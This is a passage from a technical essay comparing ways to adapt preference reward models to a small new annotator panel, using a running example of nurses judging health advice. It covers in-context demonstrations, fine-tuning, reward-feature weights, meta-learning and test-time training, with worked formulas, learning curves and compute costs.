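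Training, as well as size, affects whether a model follows reversed labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning weakened this ability. Fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it, although the training included no reversed labels. On some datasets, the models then followed reversed labels much more often than chance. This fits the conclusion of *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* about the need for fine-tuning.

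Small models still had this problem in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), where their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one sentiment dataset and 52.6% on another, close to chance. In a task with two labels, no answer can match both the true and the reversed label, so the paper's emphasized finding that none did is true by definition.

In these experiments, following the demonstrations meant calling a good review "negative", which contradicts the meaning of the word. A reversed preference label contradicts only the model's own ranking of the answers, so it may be easier to follow. A large current judge may well have a much higher flip rate than Wang and colleagues' small models. A developer can check this by running the judge twice on the same comparisons.

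### Order and position

Some predictions may change for reasons unrelated to preferences. Unlike GPO, a model that reads demonstrations as text may be sensitive to their order, so the developer should also shuffle the demonstrations with their labels intact and count how many initially correct predictions change. If shuffling alone changes 10% of them, a flip rate of 14% is weak evidence that the model uses the labels. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline, so the influence of the labels may be even smaller than their figure suggests.

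The position of the answers within a demonstration could bias the test in the other direction. If every demonstration in training lists the chosen answer first, the model may learn to identify the preferred answer by its position and ignore the word "chosen". Reversing the labels without moving the texts would then leave its predictions unchanged, and the flip rate would be low even though the model had registered the preferences correctly. Wang and colleagues tried instructing the model to go by the labels rather than the order of the answers, but they don't describe the order they used. Randomising the order in training avoids the problem.

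With real annotators, a developer cannot filter the reversed sets as Wang and colleagues did, because nobody knows what a nurse with the opposite taste would choose. The developer could instead ask crowdworkers to label the same thirty comparisons and replace the nurses' labels with theirs. Both groups would also need to label the test comparisons. A model that learns correctly from the labels should change its prediction where the two groups' majorities differ and keep it where they agree. This would measure whether the model can distinguish one real population from another, which the test on simulated users does not.

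## Fitting weights to the new annotators' labels

When a developer trains on the nurses' labels, each label enters the loss directly. If a nurse rejected the longer answer, the training step lowers that answer's score relative to the other one, and the opposite label would have raised it. By contrast, labels placed in a model's input can fail to affect its scores, as they mostly did in the small reward models with a 14% flip rate. Whether the change from training will carry over to comparisons the nurses have not labelled is less certain, and depends largely on how many weights the developer fits relative to the number of labels.

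### A whole model or an adapter for each person

Thonet and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama's weights separately for each simulated user. The resulting models picked the user's choice on 97.9% of the role-playing questions they had trained on, 35 points more than on new ones, so they clearly overfitted. A low-rank adapter memorised less, picking the user's choice on 78.7% of the training questions, but it was about 4 points less accurate than full fine-tuning on new role-playing questions and about equally accurate on new ELIP questions.

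Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on users with plenty of labels. Their individual reward models were rank-16 adapters on Llama-2-7B, each trained only on one person's choices. The table shows agreement after training on the largest sets, which had 35,000 to 100,000 comparisons.

| | PersonalLLM (simulated) | Reddit TL;DR (human) | P-SOUPS (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 62% | 65% | 51% |
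| Three retrieved examples in the prompt | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Pooled, with a user ID in the input | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
| One adapter per person | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Personalized RM trains one shared model together with a vector for each user, so it learns from everyone's labels but can still distinguish between users. Dong and colleagues call individual models, which are trained separately for each user, a strong baseline. This was true for simulated users, where individual models were within 2 to 6 points of the best method. For the PersonalLLM user who usually disagrees with the majority, they raised agreement from 35% under the pooled model to 71%, compared with 57% for Personalized RM. But on TL;DR, the only dataset with human labels, individual models did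 slightly worse than the pooled one. The five workers there mostly agree, so training a separate model for each worker excluded most of the data and had little benefit.

Dong and colleagues also tested new annotators with few labels, like the nurses. They fine-tuned the pooled PersonalLLM model for one pass on 30, 100 or 300 labels from each new simulated user. Agreement fell from 74% to between 71% and 73%. Using the reward model of the most similar earlier user gave 73% to 75%. GPO, which received the same labels as demonstrations, reached 83% with 30 labels and 85% with 100, which matched individual models trained on the full dataset.

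Most tests of meta-trained models lack this comparison. Both methods built on Llama-2-7B and learned from earlier users before they received the same new labels, and demonstrations beat fine-tuning by about 12 points. But I would not generalise from this result yet. Fine-tuning made only one pass through 30 labels, which allows very few training steps, whereas Dong and colleagues had tried up to 100 passes when training on 1,000 comparisons. A better-tuned run might at least have avoided the loss. PersonalLLM's users also all derive from the same few reward models, so a new user resembles the earlier ones. With real annotators, GPO has done worse than a pooled model, both on TL;DR in the table above and in the *P-GenRM* tests with chat users.

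### Refitting the last layer

Training only the last layer leaves far fewer weights to fit, but in the experiment by Barreto and colleagues, it still gained almost nothing from ten labels per user. Their explanation is that a network trained without knowing who gave each label does not learn features that capture how people differ.

Each simulated rater liked a given text property with probability 70% and disliked it otherwise, so the average rater's weight was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on each of the 13 properties. To predict the average rater, the network only has to compute the sum of the properties, so training doesn't reward it for keeping adverbs separate from length in its final vector. A new last layer can scale that sum up or down, but it can't distinguish a user who likes adverbs and dislikes length from one with the opposite tastes.

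A network that starts from a language model surely retains some information about the separate properties. But the last layer had 1,024 coefficients, and ten labels are very few for finding the useful ones. The reward-feature model that did best in the same test had better features and only 32 coefficients to fit, so the comparison does not show how much each advantage contributed. Even with 100 labels per user, the small nonlinear networks from that experiment reached only 57.1% and 56.2%.

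### Weights on learned reward features

Reward features address both problems. The model computes a short list of scores φ(x, y) for each prompt x and answer y, and each person or group has a list of weights w of the same length:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Barreto and colleagues train the features together with a separate w for every rater. The raters share the features, so the network has to represent whatever they disagree about. The only extra information needed is which rater gave each label. For a new annotator, the developer freezes the features and fits only w.

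Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w · d), where d = φ(A) − φ(B).

This is logistic regression, with d as the input and the annotator's choice as the outcome.

Suppose the features are length and caution. In the ibuprofen question, answer A is one unit longer and one unit less cautious, so d = (1, −1). If the crowdworkers' weights are 1.2 for length and 0.2 for caution, the gap is 1.2 − 0.2 = +1.0, as before. The gap must be −0.5 to match the nurses' choices, but we cannot tell from this question alone whether they dislike length or value caution. Suppose that when two answers are equally cautious and one is a unit longer, the nurses choose the longer one 45% of the time. The length weight is then log(0.45 / 0.55) = −0.2, and the caution weight must be 0.3 so that −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. We can also use these weights to predict the nurses'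 choices in comparisons they have never labelled. If one answer is two units shorter and one unit more cautious than the other, the gap in its favour is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the nurses should choose it 67% of the time.

With individual labels, the developer reaches such weights in small steps. For one label, the step is

w ← w + α (1 − p) (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)),

where α is the step size and p is the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Starting from the crowdworkers' weights, the model gives answer B a probability of 27%. If a nurse picks B and α = 1, the weights move by 0.73 each, to 0.47 for length and 0.93 for caution, and the gap drops to −0.46. If she picks A, which the model expected, they move by only 0.27.

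Logistic regression can still overfit. With 32 weights and ten labels, some choice of weights will nearly always fit every label, and scaling those weights up improves the fit further. The developer has to stop training early, penalise large weights or start from a good guess.

Barreto and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to adapting to a panel. They used public reward models as the annotators, eight on UltraFeedback and ten on PersonalLLM, and held out each one in turn. Each model was trained on the combined choices of many people, so it represents a group's average taste. After 50 labels, reward features matched or beat both the unadapted model and the refitted last layer in most cases. But the researchers had removed the comparisons on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority, which left more disagreement than a company would probably find between nurses and crowdworkers.

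A company without records of earlier raters can have a language model propose the features. In the method of Thonet and colleagues, GPT-4o reads all the questions and candidate answers, but no labels, and suggests 20 properties on which the answers differ, such as humour. A small language model then scores every answer from 1 to 5 on each property. The method averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so an answer between 3 and 4 can receive 3.6. The method fits only the 20 weights to the user's choices.

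With Phi-4-Mini, this reward model agreed with users on 69.4% of new role-playing questions and 75.3% of new ELIP questions, 5.5 and 3.3 points more than full fine-tuning on the same labels. With Llama, it gained about 1 point on role-playing and nothing on ELIP. Its training agreement stayed between 72% and 81%, so it overfitted much less than full fine-tuning. The ELIP users were an easy case because their tastes consisted of three preferences that GPT-4o could easily name. The nurses' taste is just as easy to name, and they could object to any fitted weight that looked wrong.

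Fitting the weights for all eight ELIP users took about 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the full reward models took about 50 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. But the saving applies only to fitting. To score a new answer, the small language model has to evaluate it once for each of the 20 properties, and that computation would add up over an RLHF run.

### Starting weights learned from earlier users

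Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), a method from Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learns the starting point for w. For each earlier user, training splits the labels into a small set for adapting and a larger set for checking. It takes one step from the shared starting weights w₀,

w_user = w₀ − α × (slope of the loss on the user's adapting labels),

then changes w₀ and the reward features so that w_user predicts the user's other labels better. After many users, w₀ is a point from which one step on a few labels goes a long way. Training also gives extra weight to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly. A new user gets the same single step, which keeps the weights close to what suited earlier users and so limits overfitting.

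Cai and colleagues tested MRM on real annotators, 1,287 from PRISM and 40 from TL;DR. They trained on half of each group and adapted to the other half. The new TL;DR workers supplied 50 labels each. Most of the methods used as input the internal vectors of Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model with 8 billion weights.

| Agreement with new users | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, no further training | 59.5% | 62.6% |
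| Pooled reward model | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| Reward features (LoRe) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama judge with demonstrations and a summary | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| MRM | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| MRM on a newer Skywork-Reward | 65.2% | 69.6% |

On the same vectors, MRM beat the pooled model by 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on TL;DR. Cai and colleagues report statistically significant gains only for the version built on the newer Skywork model, and part of those gains may come from better vectors rather than better adaptation. Training on other users of the same dataset helped far more, adding about 5 points to the existing reward model before any personal labels were used.

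When Cai and colleagues removed the meta-learning and fitted each user's weights independently, agreement with new PRISM users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the pooled model. This is the most useful result for the nurses because it shows that fitting even two weights per person can do harm if the starting point is poor and there are only a few conversations per user to learn from.

The Llama judge, using Ryan and colleagues' method, came within 1.5 points of MRM on PRISM and 2.7 on TL;DR, although MRM had first learned from hundreds of other PRISM users. Neither gap is strong evidence on whether demonstrations can replace fine-tuning, because the fitted weights gained so little. The pooled model, which any developer with other users' labels could have used instead, outscored the judge on both datasets.

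### Computing a weight update from the demonstrations

Wang and colleagues propose preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), which lies between demonstrations and fine-tuning. The model takes a user's labelled comparisons as input, as it would for in-context adaptation, but uses them to make a small change to its own weights. It then judges new answers without the demonstrations in its input.

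The change affects one matrix W in some of the network's layers. When the model reads an answer, the last token produces a vector k that W multiplies. For each demonstration, the model takes this vector for the chosen answer, k⁺, and for the rejected answer, k⁻, and updates the matrix:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here η is a step size and v is a direction derived from the scoring layer's weights, which training shapes so that moving along it raises the score. An answer whose vector resembles the chosen answers more than the rejected ones is therefore pushed towards a higher score. In a single layer, the gap between two new answers A and B changes by

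η c × sum over demonstrations of (k⁺ − k⁻) · (k_A − k_B),

where c measures how strongly v affects the score.

This example again uses only length and caution in place of the much longer vectors. In one demonstration, the nurse chose an answer that was one unit shorter and equally cautious, so k⁺ − k⁻ = (−1, 0). In another, she chose one that was one unit more cautious and equally long, which gives (0, 1). For the ibuprofen question, k_A − k_B = (1, −1), and its dot product with each of these differences is −1. With ηc = 0.75, the gap changes by −1.5, from +1.0 to −0.5. Reversing the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which changes the sign of both products, so the gap rises by 1.5 to +2.5.

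Wang and colleagues prove this reversal for a network with one adapted layer. In a real network, updating one layer changes the vectors that later layers receive, so the reversal is no longer exact. Wang and colleagues measured a flip rate of 77.8% for fine-tuning, compared with 14% for in-context learning on the same test.

The formula for the gap has the same form as the one Sun and colleagues derived for in-context learning in a one-layer transformer, where each label is multiplied by a similarity. A transformer has to learn this rule, whereas P-TTT has it built in. The update is also a low-rank adapter of rank 1, since it multiplies one vector shared by all users with another that depends on the user's labels. Unlike logistic regression, it gives an expected label as much influence as a surprising one. It sums the demonstrations rather than averaging them, so thirty could change the scores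 several times as much as the four used in training. To use that many, a company would probably have to lower η or train with longer lists.

P-TTT needs meta-training too. Wang and colleagues trained the whole model on many cases to make its predictions after the update match the user's other choices. The table shows agreement on new comparisons, with four demonstrations per case and three training runs per result. Qwen has 0.5 billion weights and Llama 1 billion.

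| | UF-P-2, Qwen | UF-P-2, Llama | UF-P-4, Qwen | UF-P-4, Llama | PersonalLLM, Qwen | PersonalLLM, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 49.9% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| In-context learning | 53.3% | 51.9% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| MRM | 69.6% | 70.7% | 59.4% | 62.3% | 58.2% | 57.4% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 74.5% | 64.0% | 64.6% | 61.3% | 62.5% |

P-TTT did best in every column, and both methods that change weights far outperformed in-context learning on UF-P-2. The differences were smaller elsewhere. On UF-P-4, in-context learning beat MRM by about 1 point with Qwen and trailed it by about 2 points with Llama. Barreto and colleagues' reward features scored 61.6% in a similar test on that dataset, so most approaches scored within a few points of each other there.

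Two further experiments support the explanation that the update itself matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced the update's objective with one designed for predicting text, agreement on UF-P-2 fell from 75.4% to 50.1%. Keeping the demonstrations in the input as well as updating the weights raised agreement only from 75.4% to 75.8%, so the demonstrations added almost nothing beyond the update.

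The size of the lead is less certain, because Wang and colleagues ran all the rival methods themselves. They used the original code and tuned each method according to its own paper, but MRM learned from very small general models here instead of an 8-billion-weight reward model. Some rival methods also scored far lower than reported elsewhere. GPO reached only about 50% on PersonalLLM, where Dong and colleagues measured 83% with more labels and a larger base model. Even the pooled model scored 74% in one study and about 50% in the other, so the two versions of PersonalLLM must differ in how much their users disagree.

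These tests used only simulated annotators. The UF-P users belonged to the same two or four types as in training, and half of the PersonalLLM test cases came from users the model had already trained on. P-TTT has not yet shown an advantage with real people, and MRM's lead over a pooled model shrank to about a point when the annotators were real.

The table also lacks ordinary fine-tuning on each user's labels. Wang and colleagues timed this method but did not report its accuracy. Their results show that a model can learn much more from four labels than their in-context models did, but not whether fine-tuning on four labels works better than using the same labels as demonstrations.

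### What the model loses elsewhere

A reward model trained on the nurses' preferences should still give lower scores to answers with false statements or faulty calculations. To check whether further training weakened such abilities, Dong and colleagues used RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer in chat, reasoning and safety cases. They started with a reward model that did well on it, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it again.

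| Change in accuracy, in points | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, pooled | −9 | −9 | −5 |
| PersonalLLM, one model per person | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| TL;DR, pooled | −5 | −1 | −1 |
| TL;DR, one model per person | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | −22 | −26 | −31 |
| P-SOUPS, one model per person | −10 | −7 | −20 |

They call this a "personalization tax" and report declines of up to 20% on safety and reasoning, but their figures don't fit either claim well. For individual models, the 20-point loss was in ordinary chat, while safety fell by at most 10 points and reasoning by at most 7. The pooled model lost more than the individual models in every row, so personalisation can't be the main cause. The losses were largest on P-SOUPS, where users with opposite tastes contradict each other on nearly every comparison, so pooled training has almost nothing consistent to learn.

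The risk therefore seems to come mainly from training on labels that conflict or have little to do with general quality. The TL;DR workers judged the quality of the summaries, and their individual models lost nothing. Nurses who judge health advice on its merits are probably closer to that case. A company can run the same general tests before and after fine-tuning, and mix some of the original crowdworker comparisons into the training data. With reward features, it can also add fixed scores for safety or factual accuracy, as Barreto and colleagues suggest.

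Removing demonstrations from the input restores the original model, but while present they could distort its judgements on safety or reasoning. Dong and colleagues did not run RewardBench on prompted models, so it is unknown whether demonstrations harm these judgements less than training does.

### Run time and storage

Wang and colleagues also cite speed as a reason to avoid fine-tuning. In their tests, in-context learning took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as P-TTT to judge a batch of 32 cases, and per-user fine-tuning took 6.2 to 9.7 times as long. Fine-tuning was slowest because it took three training steps, each of which passes gradients back through the network.

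The model was reset and fine-tuned again for every test case, even when two cases came from the same user. This is a reasonable way to measure a service where each request comes from a different person with new labels, but a company with a panel of nurses would fine-tune once and reuse the result. If P-TTT takes 3 seconds per batch and fine-tuning takes eight times as long, 100,000 judgements would take about 21 hours with a new fine-tuning run each time. With one run at the start, the training time is spread over all the judgements, and each judgement takes no longer than it would with the unadapted model.

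The other methods can save work in the same way. P-TTT can keep the updated matrices, and a server can reuse its stored results for a fixed list of demonstrations, although the model still has to attend to them for each new answer. Storage is an obstacle only for full fine-tuning, since adapters are small and a panel's weights on reward features are just 20 or 32 numbers. For a panel whose labels rarely change, a fine-tuned adapter is therefore a better choice than demonstrations on run time.

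## How agreement changes with the number of demonstrations

A fine-tuned adapter costs less to run than a long list of demonstrations, but the saving is little use to the company if the adapter predicts the nurses' choices less well. Which method predicts better can depend on how many labels the nurses supply. Learning curves, which plot held-out agreement against the number of labels, tend to have different shapes for demonstrations and fine-tuning.

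### Two curves and a crossing point

With no demonstrations, an in-context model gives the same judgements for every annotator. The first few demonstrations can raise agreement a lot if the model has already learned how annotators differ, because it then only has to infer which kind of annotator the demonstrations come from. Later demonstrations mostly confirm that inference, so agreement levels off.

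Where the fine-tuning curve starts depends on the model being tuned. An existing reward model starts at its current agreement with the nurses and may then get worse, because it fits chance patterns in the first few labels. A general language model with a new scoring layer starts near 50% agreement. With enough labels, either model can learn preferences that no earlier group had, so the fine-tuning curve can keep rising after the in-context curve has levelled off.

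The crossing point is the number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes demonstrations. A standard result in statistics gives a rough estimate. If a developer fits k weights to n labels, the average loss on new comparisons exceeds the lowest loss those weights could reach by about k/(2n). Suppose that fine-tuning could eventually match the nurses' preferences exactly, while the in-context model levels off with an excess loss of b. The curves then cross where k/(2n) = b, so

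crossing point = k / (2b).

In an earlier example, a meta-trained model had seen only panels that chose the longer answer 75% or 30% of the time. The nurses chose it 5% of the time, and the model's prediction settled at 30%. Its excess loss is

b = 0.05 × log(0.05 / 0.30) + 0.95 × log(0.95 / 0.70) = 0.20.

If the developer fits 20 weights, the crossing point is 20 / 0.40 = 50 labels. If the nurses instead chose the longer answer 25% of the time, b would be only 0.006 and the crossing point would be about 1,600 labels. Fine-tuning therefore overtakes demonstrations with far fewer labels when the population is unusual. The formula works best when labels far outnumber weights, so 50 is probably too low.

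The base model affects both b and k. A model that uses demonstrations well has a smaller b, so the crossing point comes later. If the model's features already capture what the nurses care about, it needs fewer new weights, and the smaller k makes the crossing point come earlier. For an adapter, k is smaller than the number of trainable parameters, because training starts from a sensible model and stops before most of them have changed much.

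The two models' loss curves may cross even if their held-out agreement curves don't, because a model that gives the longer answer a 30% chance of being preferred and one that gives it a 5% chance both favour the shorter answer. The models favour different answers only when something else counts towards the longer one, such as its being more cautious.

### The measured curves

The table shows results for different numbers of labels. The counts are of labels from the person whose choices the model has to predict, except in the style-matching rows, where they are of example texts, and in the last row.

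| Method and model | Annotators and task | Agreement by number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained judge, Llama 3.1 8B (*P-GenRM*) | Chatbot Arena users, human | 1: 59.8%; 2: 64.6%; 3: 72.7%; 4: 72.5% |
| Meta-trained judge, Qwen2.5 7B (Li and colleagues) | Three authors, matching their style in new genres | 1: 92.3%; 3: 92.6% |
| Unmodified Qwen2.5 7B (Li and colleagues) | Same authors and task | 1: 72.4%; 3: 76.2% |
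| Reward features, 2B (Barreto and colleagues) | Simulated users with 13 likes and dislikes | 10: 70.5% |
| Small network per user, two versions, 2B (Barreto and colleagues) | Same simulated users | 10: 55.4% and 52.4%; 100: 57.1% and 56.2% |
| Weights on 20 named properties, Phi-4-Mini (Thonet and colleagues) | Eight simulated users, ELIP questions | 16: accuracy maintained; 50: 75.3% |
| GPO, Llama-2-7B (Dong and colleagues) | New simulated users, PersonalLLM | 30: 83%; 100: 85%; 300: 85% |
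| Pooled reward model, fine-tuned further, Llama-2-7B (Dong and colleagues) | Same new users | 30: 71%; 100: 73%; 300: 72% |
| One adapter per person, Llama-2-7B (Dong and colleagues) | Original PersonalLLM users, simulated | 1,000: 74%; 10,000: 81%; 100,000: 86% |
| One adapter per person, Llama-2-7B (Dong and colleagues) | Five Reddit TL;DR workers, human | 1,000: 56%; 10,000: 61%; 35,000: 62% |
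| MRM on Skywork-Reward 8B (Cai and colleagues) | New Reddit TL;DR workers, human, with 50 labels each | 100 per earlier worker: 69.0%; 150 per earlier worker: 69.5% |

Only the GPO row and the row below it compare demonstrations with fine-tuning on the same labels. The two style-matching rows can also be compared with each other, and so can the two rows for Barreto and colleagues' simulated users. Other differences between rows mostly reflect the task. For example, a judge that recognises an author's style 92% of the time is not necessarily better than one that predicts chat users' choices 73% of the time.

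Agreement in *P-GenRM* rises by 8 points between two and three demonstrations, then stops rising. The paper's explanation is that one choice may be a one-off and two cannot establish a pattern. But this doesn't explain why the judge did worse with one or two demonstrations than a pooled reward model, which reached 67.2% on the same users with none. The judge had also trained on other users' choices, so it should at least have learned what most people like. *P-GenRM* trained a separate model for each number of demonstrations, so agreement may start low because training worked poorly with short histories rather than because one choice reveals little.

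After three demonstrations, repeating each judgement helped more than adding a fourth demonstration. When the judge evaluated each comparison 32 times from the same user's choices and averaged the scores, agreement rose from 72.7% to 75.6% on Arena and from 65.3% to 67.7% on PRISM. Some of the remaining error therefore came from variation in the judge's reasoning, which more labels would not necessarily fix.

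Li and colleagues trained their judge with one example text. Giving it three improved its results in new genres by only about one comparison out of 439, though they present the improvement as evidence of strong generalisation. The unmodified 70-billion-weight Llama improved even less, from 93.7% to 93.9%. Both models were already so accurate that more examples could add little, and only the weaker unmodified Qwen improved substantially.

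In the MRM row, the new workers supplied 50 labels each in both cases. The half-point gain came from 50 more labels from each of the 20 earlier workers, or 1,000 in total. The pooled model gained 0.4 points from the same labels, which suggests that the models mainly learned more about summaries in general.

### Both methods on the same labels

In Dong and colleagues' tests on new PersonalLLM users, demonstrations stayed 12 to 13 points ahead of fine-tuning at 30, 100 and 300 labels. But the fine-tuning curve was almost flat, and the fine-tuned models had made only one pass through the new labels.

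Elsewhere in the study, Dong and colleagues argue that training should take about the same number of steps whatever the size of the dataset. Training on 300 comparisons would therefore take about 333 passes to match a single pass over 100,000. That many passes might well overfit, but the flat curve is still weak evidence of what 300 labels can achieve.

Their other curve gives a very rough idea of where fine-tuning might catch up with GPO. Individual adapters, for which they did tune the number of passes, reached 81% with 10,000 labels and 86% with 100,000. If agreement rises evenly with each tenfold increase in labels, an adapter would need about 63,000 to reach the 85% that GPO achieved with 100. But the two curves describe different simulated users, and the adapters started from a general language model. They needed 1,000 labels just to match the pooled model's 74%, so a well-tuned run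 that started from the pooled model should need fewer labels to catch up.

The results differ for other populations. On P-SOUPS, where users have opposite tastes, GPO's agreement stayed between 49% and 51% however much data Dong and colleagues used for meta-training, while individual adapters reached 74% with 1,000 labels. On the human TL;DR labels, individual adapters improved from 56% to 62%, still below the 65% that an existing reward model scored without further training. A company that already has a good reward model should therefore fine-tune it rather than start from a general model.

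Fine-tuning overtakes prompting of unmodified small models with very few labels. When Thonet and colleagues gave prompted models and fine-tuned reward models the same 50 or 64 labels, the fine-tuned models were already far ahead. They also tested fine-tuning with 8, 16 and 32 labels, but did not test prompted models at those sizes. Weights on named properties beat a fully fine-tuned reward model at every size. The weights were used with Phi-4-Mini and the fully fine-tuned model was based on Llama, which complicates the comparison, although fully fine-tuned reward models built on the two differed by only about 1 point on the full training sets.

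Cai and colleagues also varied the number of labels from new PRISM users and TL;DR workers, and report that all the methods improved with more labels. GPO did well with few labels, while LoRe, which fits weights on learned reward features, improved noticeably only when it had more.

The final results suggest that GPO does better with few labels per person and LoRe does better with more. On PRISM, where new users had about three conversations each for adaptation, GPO was 1.1 points ahead of LoRe. On TL;DR, where new workers had 50 labels each, LoRe was 0.6 points ahead. But the two datasets differ in much more than the number of labels, and the TL;DR gap is small compared with the variation between random splits of the workers. Neither method was more than about a point better than the pooled model on either dataset.

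MRM did better than both GPO and LoRe throughout, especially with few labels. Like LoRe, MRM fits weights to each person's choices, so it is hard to attribute GPO's early lead over LoRe to its use of demonstrations.

The company can measure how agreement changes with the number of labels by adapting the reward model with each method on 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the nurses' labels, and testing on the same held-out comparisons each time. It should repeat this with several random samples of each size, because a lucky set of 25 labels can produce higher agreement than an average set of 50. If fine-tuning is still improving at 200 labels and demonstrations are not, fine-tuning would probably benefit more from additional labels.

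### The cost of a longer list

Input length limits how many demonstrations can be used in context. The table assumes 600 tokens per demonstration and 100,000 judgements in an RLHF run. The last column shows the memory needed to store the processed demonstrations for reuse, assuming the model keeps 128 kilobytes per token, which is plausible for a model with 8 billion weights.

| Demonstrations | Tokens per judgement | Tokens for the whole run | Memory for stored results |
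|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.6 billion | 0.8 GB |
| 100 | 60,000 | 6 billion | 8 GB |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 60 billion | 79 GB |

A model with an input limit of 128,000 tokens has room for about 210 demonstrations, so 1,000 would not fit. The computation needed to process demonstrations also grows faster than their number. In a standard transformer, each token attends to all the earlier ones, so a list 100 times as long requires about 10,000 times as much attention computation when the server first processes it.

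Fine-tuning processes the labels a fixed number of times. Ten passes over 1,000 comparisons total 6 million tokens. Even if training takes three times as much computation per token as reading, this equals reading 18 million tokens, compared with 60 billion for demonstrations without stored results.

Prompt length affects running time even when the list is short. According to *P-GenRM*, processing a prompt with just three of the user's choices took up most of the judge's running time. Producing 24 evaluations instead of one took only 1.6 times as long, partly because evaluations based on the same choices could share the processed prompt. A company with a fixed computing budget may therefore do better with a short list and several evaluations than with a long list and only one evaluation.

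Cai and colleagues omitted the Llama judge that uses Ryan and colleagues' method from their learning curves because all the examples together exceeded its input limit. Their curves therefore can't show whether a judge that reads the full texts would have continued to improve.

### Demonstrations that add nothing new

A hundred demonstrations can contain much less information than one would expect from their number. Suppose the model is deciding between two equally likely types of annotator. Given two otherwise similar answers, one type chooses the longer answer 75% of the time and the other type 30% of the time. One label on such a comparison provides on average 0.15 bits of information about the type, and 1 bit would be enough to identify it. On a comparison where one type chooses a particular answer 90% of the time and the other type 10%, a label provides 0.53 bits, about 3.5 times as much.

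If one answer contains an obvious factual error and both types of annotator reject it 95% of the time, the label gives no information about the annotator's type. A label on a comparison where both types choose at random is equally uninformative, even though the model can't predict it. Choosing the comparisons the model is least sure about can therefore waste the nurses' time. The useful comparisons are those on which plausible annotators would disagree with each other.

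Near-duplicates are another source of redundancy. Thonet and colleagues had GPT-4o write 200 role-playing situations, then removed those that were too similar, which left 129. They did this mainly to keep near-copies of training situations out of the test set, but a company could use the same check before asking nurses to label anything. Similar questions are not always redundant, though. Two comparisons about ibuprofen may reveal different preferences if the answers differ in length in one and in caution in the other, so a check for redundancy should also cover how the two answers in each comparison differ.

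### Choosing examples instead of sampling them

There is little evidence that selected examples work better than random ones. Dong and colleagues retrieved the three training examples most similar to each new question. On PersonalLLM, agreement was 50% with a pool of 1,000 examples and 51% with a pool of 100,000. The larger pool must have contained closer matches, yet they made no difference. But the Llama-2-7B model that read the examples performed no better than guessing, so the result reflects that model's limits more than the value of retrieval.

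*P-GenRM* has a more useful comparison with real chat users. It tested unmodified Llama judges using either a user's earlier choices in the prompt or the method of Ryan and colleagues, which selects demonstrations and adds a written summary of the user.

| | User's earlier choices | Selected demonstrations and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, 8B | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| Arena, 70B | 58.7% | 63.1% |
| PRISM, 8B | 56.2% | 54.7% |
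| PRISM, 70B | 57.1% | 58.2% |

The selected version did better in three of the four cases, but the Arena figures have standard errors of about 2 points. The results also can't separate the effect of selection from that of the summary. Keeping the comparisons the judge got wrong, which this method discards, might work better.

VPL instead chooses which comparisons to ask a new user about, so that it can estimate the user's vector from fewer answers. This is closer to what a company needs, since the company can choose comparisons before the nurses label them and so save the nurses' time. Selecting from comparisons they have already labeled saves only tokens.

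When examples come from other people, adding more can lower agreement. When P-GenRM supplemented the user's own choices with those of 16 similar users instead of eight, agreement fell from 75.9% to 72.6% on Arena and from 68.1% to 64.6% on PRISM. The method picks the most similar users first, so the additional eight were less similar to the user.

The company could reasonably start by having the nurses label a small random set of comparisons and checking where their choices differ from the existing reward model's predictions. It can then ask them to label more comparisons like those, such as ones between a short referral and a detailed explanation. It should still include some on which nurses and crowdworkers probably agree, because a list of only disagreements could suggest that nurses reject whatever crowdworkers like. The held-out comparisons should remain a random sample of what callers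 ask, or the measured agreement will describe only the contested cases.

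## Preferences unlike those seen in training

A meta-trained model can stop improving before it matches a new panel, as in the earlier example where the prediction for the nurses settled at 30% instead of 5%. Sun and colleagues claim a more basic limit, calling in-context adaptation to new people from binary labels "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data".

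The proof supports only the explanation that demonstrations fail because of how the model uses the labels. If that is the cause, fine-tuning could still succeed. Fine-tuning would fail too if the labels lacked the necessary information, because it learns from the same labels.

### From labels to an average to weights

The argument assumes that everyone shares the same known reward features, so people differ only in their weights w. Choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with a score gap of w · d when two answers' features differ by d.

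The model is the one-layer transformer described earlier. Its attention is linear, meaning that it omits the softmax (the step that turns attention scores into positive shares adding up to 1). Sun and colleagues fix everything in it except one matrix, U. Its prediction then takes two steps:

m = average of (label × d) over the demonstrations

predicted gap = (Uᵀm) · d_new

This is the formula from the first ibuprofen example with its terms regrouped. The two demonstrations in that example averaged −0.5 for length and 0.5 for caution. Halving those averages gave estimated weights for the nurse of −0.25 and 0.25, and so a gap of −0.5.

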